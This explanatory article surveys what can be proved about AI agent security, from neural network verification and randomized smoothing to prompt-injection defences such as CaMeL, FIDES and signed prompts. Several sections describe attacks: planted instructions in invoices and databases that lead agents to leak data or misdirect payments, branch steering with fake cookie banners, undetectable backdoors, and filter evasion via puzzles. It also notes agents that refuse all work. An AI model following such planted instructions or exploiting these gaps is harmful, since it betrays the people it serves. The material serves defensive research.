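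Tests also find faults that developers can fix. OpenAI reruns successful attacks from earlier rounds against each new model to check that old weaknesses have not returned. A fixed set works well for this, but finding new weaknesses takes variety, so the attack tool described in Help Net Security's report received an extra reward for successes that used an unfamiliar technique. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average against agents trained this way, but attackers who rewrote their texts about 250 times still exploited up to 10 percent of the 40 known weak spots.

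Testers should measure usefulness along with security, because an agent that refuses every invoice has an attack success rate of zero. In one of the same experiments, a detector blocked slightly more attacks than the new training did, but the agent it protected completed only 16 percent of its users' tasks.

Rankings are reliable when the differences are large. A company has good reason to choose a model that fails within 15 attacks 2.3 percent of the time over one that fails 94.3 percent of the time, but not over another Gemini model for which Gray Swan measured 2.5 percent. The order can also change with the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest model in the 2026 competition, but two other models did worse when Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks.

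The company can therefore use published attack rates to shortlist models, then have skilled people attack its own agent with all the safeguards in place.

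## What can be proved about the model itself?

A proof can cover every input in a stated set, including ones no tester would think of, whereas an attack test tries only some inputs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the same distinction. Verifying a neural network determines whether any input in a stated set can change the output, and produces a certificate instead of a test score. Researchers can now do this for fairly large image classifiers, but they can prove very little about the language models inside agents, partly because the models are too big and partly because nobody can write down exactly what the proof should establish.

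### How a verifier works

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, Φ, that turns one list of numbers into another. The verifier also needs a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines its task as showing that

> for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

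Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent uses a tiny network to score how unusual an invoice's amount is. The input x runs from −1, far below the supplier's usual amount, to 1, far above it. The network computes

> a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), score = a + b

The company wants a proof that the score never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the layers:

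1. x lies between −1 and 1, so −x does too.
2. ReLU removes the negative values, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
3. The score is therefore at most 1 + 1 = 2.

This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because a and b can never both be 1. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general principle. The verifier replaces each operation with one on simple geometric shapes, and each shape must contain every output the network could produce. If the whole shape is safe, so is the network. But the shape may also contain outputs that never occur, so a failed proof doesn't mean the property is false.

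The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, b is 0. If x is negative, a is 0. The score is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the property.

Splitting can double the number of cases for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. With 300 of them, there could be 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Better bounds reduce the need to split. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2, so a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels out, leaving a bound of 1 on a + b without any splitting.

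If the company had asked for a proof that the score never exceeds 0.8, the verifier should have found a counterexample, such as x = 0.9. On larger networks, the verifier may run out of time before reaching a result.

### From collision avoidance to image classifiers

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier dedicated tools had managed only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It temporarily allows some ReLU nodes to have the wrong values, repairs them one at a time, and splits a node into two cases only when necessary.

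Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the ACAS Xu networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have now resolved all 186 ACAS Xu cases, each within a time limit of under two minutes. The property was false in 47 of them. The winner among the 13 entrants was α,β-CROWN, which uses straight-line bounds like the one above and splits any case they don't settle into smaller ones. It had already won four years in a row by 2024, according to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The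 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked it first again. In 2026 it resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. The table gives some of its results.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
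| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the competition. Its 18 properties cover changes to particular images, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. That is impressive for a network of this size, but the proofs apply only to images close to those tested.

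The transformers are a better guide to language models, which have the same basic architecture. This benchmark's designers used fewer layers and simplified some operations to make verification feasible, but the winner still left 77 of the 200 cases undecided. The smallest language model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 600 million parameters, nearly 8,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

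Most of the image properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. As with differential privacy, a network can have this property without being correct. One that approved every invoice would be perfectly robust. Networks trained to be easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. One of the competition's classifiers for small photographs was right on 57 percent of ordinary test images, and provably right on only 35 percent when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

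The verifier is part of the trusted base, and verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported results from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main track, although its developers built it in two months and had Anthropic's Claude write most of the code. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. Those proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most cases where a standard search could find a counterexample, so the competition would probably not have caught a false proof. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that others can check.

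Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a network can violate a proven limit when its output is very close to that limit.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the layers at all. They run a classifier f on many noisy copies of an input and take the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier is

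> g(x) = the class c for which P[f(x + ε) = c] is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and σ is its typical size for each input value. If the top class has probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

> R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

In this formula, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and is unrelated to the network Φ above. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

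For a given p, the worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary between two classes. If 99 percent of the noisy copies fall on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations (2.33σ) from the input, so the input can move that far before half of the copies fall on the other side and the answer can change.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 1.16, with each colour value running from 0 to 1. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. A change of that size spread evenly over all of them is 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 per value, which is less than one grey level in 255. An attacker could also change a single value from zero to its maximum and stay within the radius, but not two.

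The true p is unknown, so the program has to estimate it by sampling. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, the bound on p rises to 0.99997, but the radius rises only to about 2. More noise also enlarges the radius, but it makes the image harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers at a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent of test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

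This kind of certificate works for a network of any size because nobody has to look inside the network, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball-shaped region around the input, and that other researchers have proved limits on the method.

### Certificates for language models

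The proofs in the competition's one text benchmark cover only a small classifier and leave out the language model that processes the text. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers reworded each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier had to prove that the small network assigns the same class to every point in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

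Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, so the network could be better than they suggest. But the proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply.

Smoothing seems more promising for large models because it doesn't depend on their size. However, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for words, since nothing lies halfway between two of them. Researchers therefore change characters or words at random.

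SmoothLLM is a defence of this kind against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes some of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the proof of its certificate. If α is the probability that the attack fails on one randomly altered copy, the probability that it fails on at least half of them is

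> Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 98.8 percent of the time. With α = 0.4 it works only 25 percent of the time, and adding more copies makes it worse.

The proof derives α from the assumption that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this on two kinds of attack, one that searches for effective strings of characters and one that uses ordinary language, and found that the assumption rarely holds because the success rate falls gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimates the bounds from data. This assumption is more realistic and the mathematics is sound, but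 the guarantee still depends on the kind of measurement it was meant to replace. The data come from known attacks, and a new attack may survive character changes much better.

SmoothLLM would also be awkward for the accounts-payable agent. It would call the model eleven times for each invoice, once per copy. If it changed 10 percent of the characters at random, a 20-character account number would be unchanged in only about 12 percent of the copies.

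These methods generally require a lot of computation. *CluCERT* (2025) says this is because earlier text certificates call the language model so many times. It filters the input first, aiming to get stronger certificates with less computation. The certificate then applies to changes in the filtered text, so the filter's errors need to be assessed separately.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bounds to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether tiny shifts in the numbers that represent the input can change the next token. At a shift of 0.002, the method certified 40 percent of the cases. Its bounds include a safety factor of 2 because a smaller one had allowed some false certificates. The larger factor produced none in 450 checks, but these certificates are not strict proofs because they rely on that test result. They also cover only one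 token, while an agent's answer can have hundreds, and shifts this small are probably not enough to turn one input word into another.

### Nobody can specify "harmless"

Even a perfect verifier needs a specification. Writing one is easy for the collision-avoidance networks, because engineers can express "close and on a collision course" as ranges of five input numbers. "Harmless", however, has no agreed formal definition over text.

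One reason is that harm, like fraud, depends on facts outside the text. Sending a clerk a message with a supplier's account number is part of the agent's job, but sending the same message to a stranger is a leak. A specification based only on the text can't distinguish these cases.

A company could choose a substitute that it can define precisely. It might forbid certain strings, such as account numbers, but the agent could spell out the digits as words. It might instead require that a second model, acting as a judge, score every output as harmless. This is a proper mathematical specification because the judge is also a function. But an agent proved to meet it could still produce harmful outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmless, and attackers have found many mistakes in models used as detectors.

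Robustness avoids the need to define harm, but it's often the wrong property for text. A photo of a stop sign should keep its label when the pixels change slightly, but changing one digit of an invoice amount should change the payment, and adding "do not" before "pay" should prevent it. To tell which changes should matter, the designer again has to define what the text means.

People can specify narrower rules about the agent's actions, such as the supplier-register check, but ordinary software can usually enforce those without a proof about the model.

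### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to give much more ambitious guarantees. A guaranteed safe system has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

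The guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. For the agent that pays invoices, the world model would describe the bank, the suppliers, the clerk and anyone who might send a hostile email. The specification might be that the company loses no more than 5,000 dollars in a month. The verifier would have to show that the probability of a larger loss is, say, below one in a million. Such a guarantee is closer to what the finance department wants than a statement about pixels, because it covers the consequences of the agent's actions.

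Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the idea in its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched with a budget of £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The original plan was to have advanced AI help people write world models and proofs, and to test the results in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials. People could then use a powerful AI they didn't trust, because a much simpler program would check the proof it supplied.

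The most serious objection is that the world model may be inaccurate or incomplete. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to turn it into a strong guarantee about the real world. If the model leaves out a way to cause harm, the proof doesn't cover it. For example, proving that an AI's advice will never help to cause an epidemic would require a model of how people, laboratories and diseases will respond to that advice.

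Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does not require the world model to be complete, and the level of detail depends on the specification and the use. Where something is uncertain, the model should, if possible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than could really occur. An electricity grid, for example, has well-understood physics and clear limits on voltage and current.

However, a more cautious world model leaves fewer actions that can be proved safe. If the accounts-payable agent's model allows that a criminal could control any supplier's mailbox and bank account, hardly any payment is provably safe. If the model excludes that possibility, the company has to justify the assumption some other way. The proposal therefore looks workable for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings, but much less so for a general assistant whose effects depend on what people do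 with its answers. An explicit world model would still be useful, because other people could inspect it and point out what it leaves out.

### What the impossibility results rule out

The theorems that seem to show that an AI system cannot be proved safe all depend on assumptions, and none is quite that general.

Rice's theorem (1953) applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem assumes a Turing-complete programming language and programs with unlimited time and memory.

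Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving something about a particular program, writing programs so that they are easy to prove correct, or using a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". It also doesn't apply to a network with a fixed input size, because such a network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. An agent in a loop could in principle run forever, but the company can limit its number of steps. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation that verification takes. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

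Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, consider a model's vulnerability to prompts. They treat the model's output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part, with weight 1 − α. The user's prompt s changes the odds between them:

> odds of bad behaviour after s = α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

Suppose α is one in a million, and the attacker can find sentences that are each twice as likely under the bad part as under the good one. After 20 such sentences the odds are about even, because 2^20 is roughly a million. After 30 they are about a thousand to one in favour of bad behaviour. If training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

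The theorem therefore implies that if a behaviour has any weight, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. It requires that the two parts exist and stay distinguishable at any prompt length, and that prompts can be as long as necessary. Real models may not divide so neatly. Limiting prompt length would also help, since ten sentences in this example raise the odds only to one in a thousand. But the result is a good reason to doubt that training can provide a guarantee if it only makes bad behaviour rare.

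Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their first result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. The company can add a hidden check that makes any classifier change its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A customer who can only query the classifier cannot efficiently find an input on which the altered version differs from the original, because that would amount to forging a signature.

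Goldwasser and colleagues' second result is stronger but narrower. In certain simple types of network that use random features, a backdoor can remain undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof depends on the assumption that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover modern language models.

The second result also limits verification. If no efficient program can distinguish a clean network of this type from a backdoored one, an efficient verifier that certifies the clean ones as robust would wrongly certify the backdoored ones too. An efficient verifier that never issues a false certificate would have to return "unknown" for nearly all networks of this type. The customer would need other evidence, such as proof of how the trainer chose the random numbers.

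Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that sit outside a language model and look for harmful prompts or outputs. They show that for some models no efficient prompt filter works, because an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't. The result assumes that such time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter has less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues also find a similar barrier for output filters in some settings, and conclude that alignment can't come from adding separate filters to a model.

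That conclusion is broader than the theorem. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that every model in use is one of them. It also assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model, since an equally powerful filter could solve the puzzle too. That assumption is often realistic, because companies prefer small, cheap filters. But the theorem is about recognising harmful text, which the program that checks account numbers doesn't have to do.

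## What can be proved about the software around the model?

Engineers can prove much more if they don't rely on the model to behave well. They assume that an attacker controls whatever the model outputs after reading an invoice, then prove that this output still can't trigger certain actions. As with the program that checks account numbers, the proof is about ordinary software and can cover every possible invoice, but here it establishes limits on which tools the agent can use and with what data.

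Most of these proofs rely on information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s. The system labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that data inherits the label. A program checks the labels before each action, so it doesn't have to interpret the text.

### An invoice goes through CaMeL

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It extends the dual LLM pattern, in which an attacker can still falsify the data that the reading model extracts. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison, who proposed the pattern, acknowledges this flaw.

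CaMeL closes this gap by tracking the data as well. Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to queue a payment for the latest invoice from Northfield Paper.

1. The planning model sees the clerk's request and a description of the tools, but not the invoice. It writes a short program:

```
invoice = read_latest_invoice("Northfield Paper")
amount  = ask_reader("What is the total due?", invoice, type=number)
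account = look_up_account("Northfield Paper")
queue_payment(account, amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the invoice and labels it as outside data.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total. The interpreter accepts only a number and gives it the invoice's label.
4. The interpreter fetches the account number from the supplier register and labels it as trusted.
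5. Before queueing the payment, the interpreter applies the company's policy for that tool. The policy might require that the account come from the register and that any amount taken from outside data be under 500 dollars. If the payment breaks the policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the clerk.

The second model may follow a hidden instruction to email out the supplier list, but no email will be sent because the program has no line that sends one. The attacker can still inflate the payment amount, up to the limit. If the planning model had taken the account number from the invoice, the label would have shown that source and the policy would have stopped the payment. The separate program that compares account numbers gives the same protection for one field, and CaMeL extends it to every value.

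*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of this guarantee control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls can only follow a program that depends on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside data may select between branches of the program but can't add new ones. The second part is that every call satisfies the policy.

The trusted base includes the interpreter, the policies, the labels, the tools, the clerk's request and, to some extent, the planning model. The planning model doesn't have to resist malicious invoices, because it never receives them. But if it has a backdoor that an ordinary word in the clerk's request can trigger, it could write a harmful program that only the policies could stop.

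Attacks can also succeed when control-flow integrity holds. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes reruns of CaMeL with its policies switched off. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the program would carry out almost anything the file asked for. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though every action the agent took was in the program.

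### How much work CaMeL can still do

Researchers usually measure how much such protection reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks with the AgentDojo benchmark. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, where attackers plant instructions in the data. Debenedetti and colleagues first reported that CaMeL completed 67 percent of the tasks. A revised version of their paper gives 77 percent, compared with 84 percent for an agent without protection.

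Other researchers have had worse results with CaMeL. When *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the published code for its own tests, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. SecureClaw's system completed 59 and let a few attacks through. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL with the policies off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category got through. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The set-ups differed, so these results don't establish a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion, but they do show that the reduction depends heavily on the configuration.

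One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. With these descriptions, CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks than unprotected agents on a benchmark of industrial tasks with several cooperating agents, averaged over five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. Better models therefore seem to reduce the loss, although these tests used no security policies, which would have blocked some further tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters, because its programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

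### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so an agent may do an hour of work before the interpreter blocks the last step. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program first. Their software turns the program into a diagram of all its possible states, and a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. One of their rules is

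> AG (send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one derived from untrusted data. This rule is too strict for the accounts-payable agent, since every amount comes from an invoice, but the company could keep the part about the recipient. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path and the planning model tries to repair the program. The agent has not used any tools at this point, so there is nothing to undo.

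The method can also handle rules about things that must eventually happen, such as a rule that every invoice the agent opens ends up either in the queue or with a clerk. CaMeL's separate checks on each call can't naturally express such a rule. However, the method treats a loop as if it could run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs. Nikolaou and colleagues also use a language model to translate rules from English into logic. If the translation is wrong, the proof can be valid without showing that the program follows the intended rule.

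### Safe agents can form an unsafe system

A company might divide the invoice work between a reading agent, a payment agent and a coordinator, each protected by CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the combination can still be unsafe. They asked a coordinator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinator followed their original programs, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated such messages as requests from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a line that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

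Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if users can ask for one tool's output to be included in a request to another agent, any hierarchical system with at least two such agents and one untrusted source violates control-flow integrity for some request. Their remedy gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model is never given the contents of the data channel.

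They tested this with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2 percent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the two channels. The attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The structural argument is a better reason to expect the two channels to stop new attacks. The two channels reduced task completion on the industrial benchmark by another 3.2 percentage points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

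Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planning model write every possible branch of a program in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest models.

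Foerster and colleagues then attacked their own design with an advertisement that looked like a cookie banner. The program already included a step to close such banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. This attack, which they call branch steering, succeeded without breaking control-flow integrity. A policy is also of little use here, because "click at these coordinates" may mean anything from closing a window to deleting a file. Foerster and colleagues conclude that defences against false data on a screen will have to be probabilistic.

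### FIDES decides one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also uses labels. Its planning model can choose each step after seeing the trusted results of the previous ones, instead of writing the whole program in advance. FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, which the model can pass to tools by name. The model may open a variable, but FIDES then treats everything it does afterwards as influenced by untrusted data.

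When the system computes z from x and y, it combines their labels:

> label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that covers both. Combining "trusted" with "untrusted" gives "untrusted". For privacy, a label can list the permitted readers, and the combination keeps only those on both lists. If finance and legal may read a contract, and finance and the supplier may read an invoice, then only finance may receive a summary of both.

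Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The agent may send data only to people allowed to read it.

FIDES can also get a restricted answer from hidden text, such as a yes or no to whether an invoice is a credit note. An attacker can falsify the answer but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. The company should still limit how many such answers the agent can collect, since 34 yes-or-no answers can specify any ten-digit account number.

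The theorem about FIDES concerns confidentiality. Take any sequence of steps, and let g be its combined effect on the stored data. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of that data that differ only in their secrets, which we can write as d₁ =ₗ d₂. Then

> if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets can't change anything an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues call this explicit secrecy. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, and that the labels, the tools, the agent's configuration and the user's messages are trustworthy. The rule about payments needs no such theorem, because the program refuses any payment with the wrong label.

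With the checks on, none of the attacks that Costa and colleagues ran on AgentDojo achieved a result that the policies forbade. This was true even of an ordinary agent with the same checks, although that agent became much less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
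|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

GPT-4o is an old model, and FIDES did better with the stronger o1. But a better model wouldn't prevent many of the banking failures, because they were by design. The user asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the policy forbids.

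A person can approve such actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair, because a cautious company would have people approve that agent's consequential actions anyway. So they count how many approvals each agent needs. Their agent, which builds on FIDES and is given the policies in advance, needed about half as many as FIDES in the best case. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. For example, if an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and the agent does all ten.

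That saves time, but it makes the user part of the trusted base. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and an instruction buried in a long email would be harder to notice.

### Signed prompts

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use cryptography to record where instructions came from. As an agent works, it turns the user's request into smaller prompts, and these may lead to others. Each prompt carries a digital signature, a link to the prompt it came from and a list of permissions. The permissions follow the rule

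> allowed(new prompt) = allowed(parent) ∩ allowed(tool) ∩ allowed(organisation)

The symbol ∩ means that a permission remains only if it is on all three lists. Anything that even one list forbids stays forbidden.

Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems: permissions never grow along a chain of prompts, a prohibition applies to every later prompt, chains can't exceed a maximum length, and no later prompt can reach a resource that the original request denied. Each proof takes a few lines, since an intersection can't be larger than any of its sets. The trusted base includes the signing keys, the cryptography, the policies and the programs that check every call.

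If the clerk's request to the accounts-payable agent excludes editing suppliers' bank details, this could guarantee that no invoice gets the agent to edit them. But the agent is allowed to queue payments. If a malicious invoice gets it to queue a payment to the wrong account, the agent signs the new prompt with its own key and the signature is valid. Rajagopalan and Rao also protect the agent's memory with a chain of hashes, but the invoice enters that chain legitimately as the result of an authorised tool call. They write that an attacker would have to break the cryptography, but this is true only if the attacker needs permissions the agent doesn't already have.

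Agents become less useful because their permissions can only shrink. If an agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another database, it can't get access under the user's original request, so the user has to start again with a broader request.

### Constraints during generation

*Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDA, a method that enforces a policy while a diffusion language model generates text. These models start from masked or random text and repeatedly revise the whole passage. At each revision, CoDA finds the sensitive fields, such as a payment's recipient, and replaces the model's probabilities with the closest ones the policy allows.

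Suppose the model assigns a probability of 85 percent to the attacker's account, 10 percent to Northfield's and 5 percent to another registered supplier's, and the policy allows only registered accounts. If we treat each account as a single word, CoDA removes the attacker's account and scales up the other two probabilities to 67 percent for Northfield and 33 percent for the other supplier, so the money can't go to the attacker but may still go to the wrong supplier.

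This protection works by construction if the policy is correct and CoDA finds every sensitive field. Cardei and colleagues report that when they supplied the correct policy for each task, no attack succeeded, even from attackers who adapted to the defence. In practice, a language model would often have to derive the policy from the user's request, and its mistakes could allow attacks or block legitimate work. Cardei and colleagues describe the effect on usefulness as small.

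A conventional check after generation could refuse the same payments. But CoDA also lets the model revise its output into a permitted action, so the task doesn't have to end in an error.

### Verified policy engines

A bug in a policy engine can undermine every other safeguard. Amazon built Cedar, an open-source policy language and engine, with this in mind. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) describes how the developers wrote a formal model of the engine and used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove properties of the model. For example, they proved that the engine refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a rule forbidding something always overrides one permitting it. The first property is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

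The proofs apply to the formal model, while customers run a faster version written in a different programming language. The developers compare the two on large numbers of random inputs, so the match between them has been tested but not proved. Writing the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and random testing found 21 more. The trusted base also includes the application that calls Cedar. Cedar's proofs don't help if the accounts-payable software supplies the wrong supplier name or skips the check.

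Verifying the engine does not reduce usefulness, because any loss comes from the rules that the company writes. To catch some mistakes in those rules before they cause harm, Cedar's developers also offer a tool that translates rules into logic, so that a solver can determine, for example, whether a new set of rules would allow any payment that the old set refused.

### "Provable", "100 percent" and "99 percent"

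Vendors and researchers often use the language of proof for claims broader than what they have proved. Debenedetti and colleagues claim "provable security" for CaMeL and have a strong argument from its design. But they also acknowledged a lack of formality, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists a machine-checked proof as future work. The 77 percent is the measured share of tasks the agent completed, which doesn't guarantee that it will complete the next one.

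Rajagopalan and Rao, one of whom works for a company that sells security for AI agents, report "100% detection with zero false positives" on representative attacks in six categories. Their four theorems prove that permissions can't grow, but they don't imply this result. Detection depends on which attacks the researchers tried, and some of their defences use a language model to judge whether a prompt has drifted from the user's request.

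Amazon Web Services advertised its Automated Reasoning checks in 2025 with "up to 99% verification accuracy". The product checks a model's answers against a company's written rules. A language model first translates the rules and the answer into formal logic, and a solver then compares them. The solver's step is a proof, but the 99 percent figure also covers the translation. Even if the figure held for the accounts-payable agent, it would mean ten errors in a month of 1,000 invoices. Willison calls 99 percent "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1 percent.

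### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is the equivalent of a policy check for machines that move. A simple, checked component overrides a complex controller before the machine leaves a safe region. Engineers already use this method on aircraft and robots.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine, engineers have verified a simple backup, and a decision program switches between the two. Engineers prove that the backup can keep the machine safe starting from any state in some set R, and that the decision program always switches before the machine can leave R. Neither proof depends on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network.

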